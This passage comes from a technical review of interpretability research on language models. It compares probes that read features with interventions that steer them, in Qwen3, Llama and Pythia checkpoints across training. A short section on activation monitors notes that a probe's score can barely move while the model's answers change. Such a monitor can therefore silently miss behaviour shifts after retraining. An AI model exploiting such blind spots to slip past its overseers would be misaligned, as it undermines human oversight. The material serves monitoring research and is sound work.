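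Failure with several methods is stronger evidence, but still not proof. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) probed for whether a model was about to answer correctly, then tried to raise its success rate with seven kinds of intervention, including the probe's direction, the difference between averages, and three trained adapters. None worked consistently on new questions. The evaluations were small, with only 12 tasks for one of the adapters. It is also unclear whether any intervention should have worked, because a model can represent that it is likely to fail without having the knowledge to succeed.

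A better test is to patch in the whole activation from an input that differs only in the concept, because this avoids having to guess the right direction. If the output does not change and no other part of the model compensates, that is much stronger evidence that the model does not use the feature at that point.

### Hierarchical concepts in Qwen3 14B

The same caution applies to Qwen3 14B, in which *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* found categories that were easy to read but hard to change. To change the category of "Paris", for example, the researchers subtracted a direction for "part of France" and added one for "part of Germany". The edit counted as a success if the model then gave "Germany" a higher probability than "France".

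Across five subject areas, readouts of the category from Qwen3 14B were correct 58% to 90% of the time, but edits succeeded only 12% to 55% of the time. The gap was widest for organisms, at 80% for reading and 12% for editing. In Llama 3.2 3B, the corresponding figures were 90% and 65%.

The weak response is partly due to the prompt. The main experiments listed possible answers for the model to choose from. With that prompt, the study's most basic method, which uses average activations as directions, changed the category of organisms in Qwen3 14B 15% of the time. With a plainer prompt that just continued a list of examples, the same method succeeded 54% of the time. So the low figure does not show that the model makes little use of these categories in general.

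In Llama 3.1 8B, a mapping learned from one subject area often identified categories in another, but edits based on it succeeded much less often, and almost never for some pairs of areas. This fits Shafran and Geva's finding that the directions that promote a concept depend on context.

The choice of layers mattered even more. Edits to all layers of Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 56% of the time, and edits to layers 1 to 10 alone succeeded 40% of the time. Edits to layers 12 to 21 succeeded only 4% of the time, and edits to layers 21 to 30 only 0.2%. By these later layers, the information may already have moved from the edited word to the positions after it, as grammatical number does in BERT.

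### Monitors that read and methods that push

A monitor that only reads activations does not need a direction that affects the output. A feature the network does not use can still be a reliable warning sign of a behaviour if it varies with that behaviour. The most accurate probe is therefore a sensible choice for monitoring, and restricting it to directions the output is sensitive to would lose some accuracy for no benefit.

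However, a monitor's score may not track the model's behaviour. In the truth-probe experiment, removing the 16 shared features changed 12% of the answers but shifted the probe's score by only about 5%, so an operator watching that score could have missed much of the change. Removing features that mattered mainly to the probe shifted its score far more but changed fewer answers. A monitor that works on the current model therefore needs retesting after any change to the model, such as further training.

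Methods that steer activations need a direction chosen for its effect. Shafran and Geva's formula can also help decide which positions to steer. When they steered only at the quarter of positions with the largest predicted effect, the score was on average 44% higher than when they steered at the same number of random positions.

A method can also combine two directions, reading with one and pushing with the other. Sadeghi and Becker asked their three models 4,000 trivia questions and pushed them towards "I don't know". Abstentions rose by 18 to 44 percentage points among wrong answers that the models gave inconsistently when asked again, but by only 2 to 5 points among those they repeated consistently. The push also made the models abstain on some questions they had answered correctly.

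To limit the extra abstentions on correct answers, the researchers used a probe to choose which questions to push the model on, then pushed it along the difference between averages. In Qwen, this kept 84% of the gain on inconsistent errors and cut the extra abstentions from 3 points to 0.8. In LLaMA, it kept only 65% of the gain, and in Gemma it reduced the extra abstentions only slightly. A simpler rule, which pushed only when the model was uncertain about the first word of its answer, met the researchers' target in LLaMA but not in Qwen, where the probe had met it.

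## Pythia during training: features readable before the output reflects them

Most of the experiments so far examined finished networks, so they cannot show when a feature formed or when the output began to depend on it. Researchers can study this timing in Pythia, a family of language models released for research on training, because its developers published 154 checkpoints of each model, saved over 143,000 training steps. Two 2026 studies of these checkpoints conclude that features become readable before they affect behaviour. The first has good evidence that, early in training, probes can read features that the model's answers do not yet reflect. The second makes the stronger claim that readable features have almost no causal effect for most of training, but its evidence is much weaker.

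### Availability and native expression

The first study, *Learning to Read Out*, mainly tested subject–verb agreement. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should score "are" above "is". The study measures how *available* the subject's number is by how accurately a linear probe can read it from the final hidden state, the vector that the last layer passes to the readout. It measures how *natively expressed* the number is by how often the model itself scores the right verb above the wrong one. Guessing gives 50% on both measures.

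The readout is a matrix with one row of weights for each token. A token's logit is the product of the hidden state h and that token's row w:

logit = h·w

The model therefore assigns "are" a higher probability than "is" when h·(w_are − w_is) is positive. This comparison depends on one direction in the hidden state, whereas a probe can use whichever direction best predicts the feature.

Suppose the hidden state has two numbers. The first is +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and the second is always 1. A probe on the first number is always right. The model's own accuracy depends on the difference between its two rows:

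| w_are − w_is | Score for "are" over "is", plural subject | Same score, singular subject | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −0.5) | −0.5 | −0.5 | 50% |
| (0.2, −0.5) | −0.3 | −0.7 | 50% |
| (1, −0.5) | 0.5 | −1.5 | 100% |

With either of the first two readouts, the model always answers "is". But in the second row, the subject's number already changes the score.

### The gap at step 512

In Pythia, the gap between the probe and the model was very large at step 512, 0.4% of the way through training. The sentences had either a prepositional phrase between the subject and the verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet" and "The judge by the street", or a relative clause, as in "The author that admires the senators".

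| Model and sentences | Probe, step 0 | Probe, step 512 | Model, step 512 | Model, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9B, "keys to the cabinet" | 60% | 93% | 50% | 100% |
| 6.9B, "judge by the street" | 43% | 95% | 49% | 97% |
| 1B, "keys to the cabinet" | 45% | 97% | 50% | 100% |
| 1B, "judge by the street" | 53% | 98% | 48% | 97% |
| 1B, relative clause | 56% | 100% | 22% | 79% |

The probes on untrained networks did little better than guessing, so training must have made grammatical number much easier to read from the hidden states. For the first kind of sentence, the researchers also trained probes on the prompt's words alone and on random values in place of hidden states, and both stayed near chance. They tested the hidden-state probes on nouns absent from the probes' training data, so the probes could not have succeeded by memorising which nouns are plural.

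These controls matter because another task failed one of them. After "Lisa and Jane went to the store. Jane waited. Lisa gave the ring to", the model should choose "Jane". A probe on the untrained 6.9B model already picked the right name 92% of the time, so an early gap on this task is weak evidence of what the model has learned.

The probe's lead on agreement was also short. By step 1,000, the next checkpoint in this comparison, the models had begun to choose the right verb in sentences with an intervening phrase. The probe had no lead over the 6.9B model in choosing between "himself" and "herself", because the two improved together.

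### Swapping the readout

A model's answers can improve because its hidden states change, because its readout changes, or both. Between two checkpoints, a token's logit changes by

change in logit = Δh·w + h·Δw + Δh·Δw

where h and w are the earlier values and Δ marks the change in each. If h and w were single numbers that rose from 2 to 3 and from 1 to 4, the logit would rise from 2 to 12. The three terms would be 1, 6 and 3. The outputs alone reveal only the total of 10.

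A readout swap isolates the middle term by holding the hidden state fixed and decoding it with a readout from another checkpoint. For "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B at step 1,000 ranks "is" above "are", but decoding the same hidden state with the final readout reverses that order. Over all 320 sentences of this kind, the swap raised accuracy from 80.0% to 92.5%.

The researchers then rotated the whole final readout to match the step-1,000 readout as closely as possible. Accuracy fell to 56.6%, even though a rotation preserves the angles and distances between the tokens' rows. The gain therefore came from how the final readout's rows were oriented relative to the hidden states, rather than from a better arrangement of the rows relative to one another.

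At step 512, swapping readouts did not help. In both models, the best readout from any other intermediate checkpoint scored only 48% or 49% on sentences with an intervening phrase. A slow readout alone therefore explains that gap poorly. The hidden states probably also had to change before ordinary readouts could use them. The probe shows that a readout trained specifically for the task would have succeeded at step 512, as last-layer retraining did for the bird classifiers.

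The researchers also measured how well swapped readouts predict ordinary text. On English text, which makes up most of Pythia's training data, using the step-1,000 readout on Pythia-1B's step-256 hidden states made the average loss 0.73 nats worse, and the best available swap improved it by only 0.05. Across all the text tested, the step-1,000 readout improved the average loss by 1.50 nats, but only 2.3% of those predictions were in English.

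By step 1,000, the model was using number information. Eight directions carried most of the agreement signal in the final readout. Removing them from the step-1,000 hidden states took away at most 1% of each state's length but lowered accuracy with the model's own readout from 78% to 50%.

### The logit lens

Researchers often apply a finished model's readout to its earlier layers, a method called the logit lens. They multiply an intermediate hidden state by each token's row of the readout matrix and see which token scores highest. In GPT-2, the results often look like rough predictions that later layers refine. The method can work because every layer adds to the same residual stream, so later layers often keep using the same directions.

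The logit lens can miss information that an earlier layer stores along different directions from the final layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens produced no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. The paper's tuned lens, which learns a translation from each layer to the final one, did find interpretable predictions in those earlier layers. Nadaf's steering experiments used the logit lens to check whether an answer was readable, which helps explain why a nonlinear probe could find answers that the lens missed.

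Decoding an early checkpoint's hidden states with the final readout carries the same risk, because the two did not develop together. In Pythia-1B, readouts from the same or a nearby checkpoint also decoded hidden states from late in training best.

### Changing only the readout's learning rate

To test whether how fast the readout learns affects the gap, *Learning to Read Out* trained small models with 31 million parameters. Three of them had the same starting weights and data and differed only in the readout's learning rate, which was 0.25, 1, or 4 times the usual rate.

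The experiment used how common the next token is, divided into four classes, which is a coarser property than agreement. At steps 256 and 512, the probe's lead over the model was largest with the slowest readout and smallest with the fastest. The lead disappeared by step 1,024 with the two faster readouts and by step 2,048 with the slowest. The models' final losses differed by no more than 0.06 nats.

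Because the researchers changed the training itself, this gives better evidence than the swaps did that the readout's speed affects when a feature reaches the output. But changing the readout also changes the training signal that earlier layers receive, so the hidden states differed too. Each setting had only one run. The readout held about 42% of the parameters in these models, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B, so its speed may matter less in larger models.

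### Gaps that no tested readout closed

Some gaps remained at the end of training. The table shows them for Pythia-6.9B, with the best result from any other intermediate readout.

| Task | Probe, step 0 | Probe, final | Model, final | Best other readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The author that admires the senators" | 73% | 100% | 75% | 79% |
| "The author that the senators admire" | 73% | 100% | 91% | 93% |
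| Which number is greater? | 86% | 100% | 63% | 82% |
| Which number is smaller? | 86% | 100% | 45% | 66% |
| Is this comparison true or false? | 89% | 99% | 51% | 66% |

On the first task, other readouts closed only about 15% of the gap. The number tasks are weak evidence of unexpressed knowledge because probes already did well on the untrained model. The relative clauses are stronger evidence, especially in Pythia-1B, where the probe for the first kind rose from 56% to 100% while the model reached only 79%.

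Even there, the model uses the subject's number or something closely tied to it. Half of the subjects are singular and half plural, so an output that ignored number would score about 50%. Pythia-1B scored 22% at step 512, which means it chose the wrong verb form far more often than it would have if its choice had nothing to do with number.

### An accuracy of 50% can hide an effect

A model can also be right only half the time even though number influences its scores, as in the second row of the toy example. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) give a similar counterexample in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. A label Z is 0 or 1, and the model gives class 0 a logit of 0 and class 1 a logit of Z − 2. The model always chooses class 0, so it is wrong whenever Z is 1. A probe on the hidden state recovers Z every time, but Z can also be read directly from class 1's logit.

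They used a memory task to test whether the readout in Pythia-1.4B discards information from the hidden state. The prompt lists six pairs of words, such as "lock: balance", and later gives one word and asks for its partner. They trained one decoder on the hidden state and another on the logits of the candidate words, then compared them on new questions that the final model got wrong. The decoders did about equally well, so there was no sign that the readout had discarded the information. However, with only 20 training examples per word, the test could have missed a moderate difference.

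Measures that don't require a right answer can detect a change in the output much earlier than accuracy does. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) trained small transformers on eight tasks, including sorting and multiplication. Probes could extract the right answer at checkpoints where the models could not yet give it. But the log-probability that a model assigned to the right answer reached its midpoint 3 to 15 times earlier in training than accuracy reached 50%. The output was therefore already changing for much of the time that the model seemed unable to do the task.

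*Learning to Read Out* shows that grammatical number is readable before the model reliably chooses the right verb. Number may still affect the output during that time. To find out, a researcher has to change the feature and check whether the model's output scores change.

### Steering 48 checkpoints

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, trained probes on six Pythia models (160 million to 12 billion parameters) at eight checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 143,000. The probes covered four kinds of task, such as resisting distracting words or overriding a learned expectation.

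Throughout training, even at step 1,000, the probes ranked an example with the property above one without it at least 99% of the time. The models' own answer scores became accurate much later. The 12B model's scores ranked such pairs correctly 52% of the time at step 1,000 and 91% at the end of training.

Xun then added the probe's direction to the activations and measured the change in the answer score, the right token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token. To compare this with pushes of the same length in random directions, Xun calculated

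z = (effect − average random effect) / standard deviation of random effects

and treated any z between −2 and 2 as no different from random. That was the result in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. Steering significantly lowered the right answer's score in four, all in the first 2,000 steps, and raised it in one, the 12B model at step 8,000.

The one success is probably due to chance. If steering never worked, we would still expect about two of 48 results to fall outside −2 to 2. The effect had disappeared by step 16,000, and it was smaller than the typical random effect in the 12B model. The four harmful results are harder to attribute to chance, since we would expect only about 0.3 results below −2 among the 12 from the first 2,000 steps. But no push in the study changed the average answer score by more than 0.016, which would change the odds between two tokens by less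 than 2%.

Xun concludes that features are readable long before they are causal, and that the delay does not shrink in larger models. The study had preregistered two narrower hypotheses, with tests and decision rules fixed before data collection, about whether the start of controllability shifts with model size and whether it shifts over training. Both results were "indeterminate". The estimated slope for size was +0.24 (95% confidence interval −0.60 to 0.87), and the six models split three to three on training time. Xun offers the broader claim as an explanation for why these tests were inconclusive.

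A replication on OLMo-2, another model family with public checkpoints, found the same pattern with smaller effects. It covered only two model sizes, and the preregistered rules allowed no verdict stronger than "weak" for fewer than three.

### Does the grid show that readable features are not yet causal?

Xun's grid cannot show when the features formed, because it has no untrained checkpoint. The probes were already almost perfect at the first checkpoint Xun measured. Some of that accuracy might have been present at step 0, as it was for the choice between Lisa and Jane, and the rest developed between step 0 and that checkpoint.

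The steering results are good evidence that the directions Xun tested are poor for steering, but much weaker evidence that the models did not use the features. Xun used only one kind of edit, a push at one location along the probe's direction. None of the several strengths tried had any effect, which makes it less likely that the pushes were too small. But a probe often puts weight on directions that predict a feature and barely affect the output, as Shafran and Geva found.

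Xun also argues that larger and better-trained models represent the feature more strongly in their activations but use it less, because the typical size of the activations along the probe's direction grew by a factor of up to 57 during training, while pushing the activations along that direction still had only a tiny effect. But this size could also grow because all of the activations grow, or because of a constant shift that carries no information about the feature.

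Changing a finished Pythia model's activations along a probe direction can strongly affect its output. Arora and colleagues swapped values along these directions between pairs of sentences, and the odds of the other sentence's continuation rose by a factor of about 31 to 41 on average in models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. However, their tasks differed from Xun's, and they chose the most effective word position in each layer.

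They also examined earlier checkpoints of Pythia-1B, using the rule that "any" needs a negative word before it, as in "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed any". The feature for the negative word affected the output by step 1,000, the first checkpoint Xun examined. At first, information about "No" moved directly to the end of the sentence. By step 3,000, it also passed through words in between. A feature's route to the output can keep changing after the feature begins to affect the output.

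### Larger pushes

In their memory task, Ravulapalli and Chadha tested a much larger push, half the length of the activation. On questions the model had answered wrongly, they pushed the activation from the wrong word's probe direction towards the right word's.

| Model | Step | Wrong answers | Corrected by the push | Corrected by a random push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 5 |
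| Pythia-1.4B | 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 12 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 21 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,000 | 221 | 29 | 5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 8,000 | 214 | 98 | 7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 143,000 | 182 | 159 | 15 |

At step 1,000, the push did almost nothing in the smaller model, which agrees with Xun. By step 8,000, it corrected 80% of that model's errors. But on a separate set of questions at the same step, a probe identified the right word on only 23% of the model's errors, compared with 17% for guessing among the six words. Here the push worked before the probe could read the answer well, the reverse of the order Xun proposes.

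The push may not have worked through the model's memory of the pairs, though. A probe trained to predict "balance" could find a direction that makes the model say "balance" whatever the prompt. The researchers also supplied the right answer and used different layers at different checkpoints. The experiment shows that pushing along these directions had become an easy way to change the output, but pushing along a dormant direction could do the same.

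### Sensitivity of the training loss

The gradient of the loss offers a way to measure sensitivity without pushing the activations at all. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) calculated how much of the gradient lies along the directions that a probe uses for a concept:

share = Σ ‖part of g along the concept's directions‖² / Σ ‖g‖²

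Here g is the gradient of the next-token loss with respect to the activations, and the sums run over many tokens. A random set of k directions out of d has an expected share of k/d, which is 0.8% for 16 of Pythia-1B's 2,048 dimensions. If the concept's share is 3.1%, the loss is about four times as sensitive to those directions as to random ones. The researchers expressed this ratio as a base-2 logarithm, here 2, and subtracted the value for a probe trained on random labels for each word.

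The study followed 12 concepts, including parts of speech and types of named entity, through 19 checkpoints starting at step 1. Sensitivity reached its first peak before the probe improved fastest for 11 of the 12 concepts in Pythia-410M and for 9 in Pythia-1B. For most of the grammatical and semantic concepts in Pythia-1B, this peak came between steps 64 and 1,000, so a study that starts at step 1,000 would miss it.

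This also goes against the general rule that features become readable first and causal later. But a gradient measures what would happen if the activations moved, so it cannot show that the model was already using the concept. In addition, the directions came from probes, which were still inaccurate at the earliest checkpoints. A more direct test would swap in the whole activation from a sentence that differs only in the feature, at every checkpoint from step 0. Measuring the change in the logits would reveal an effect even before the model's answers changed.
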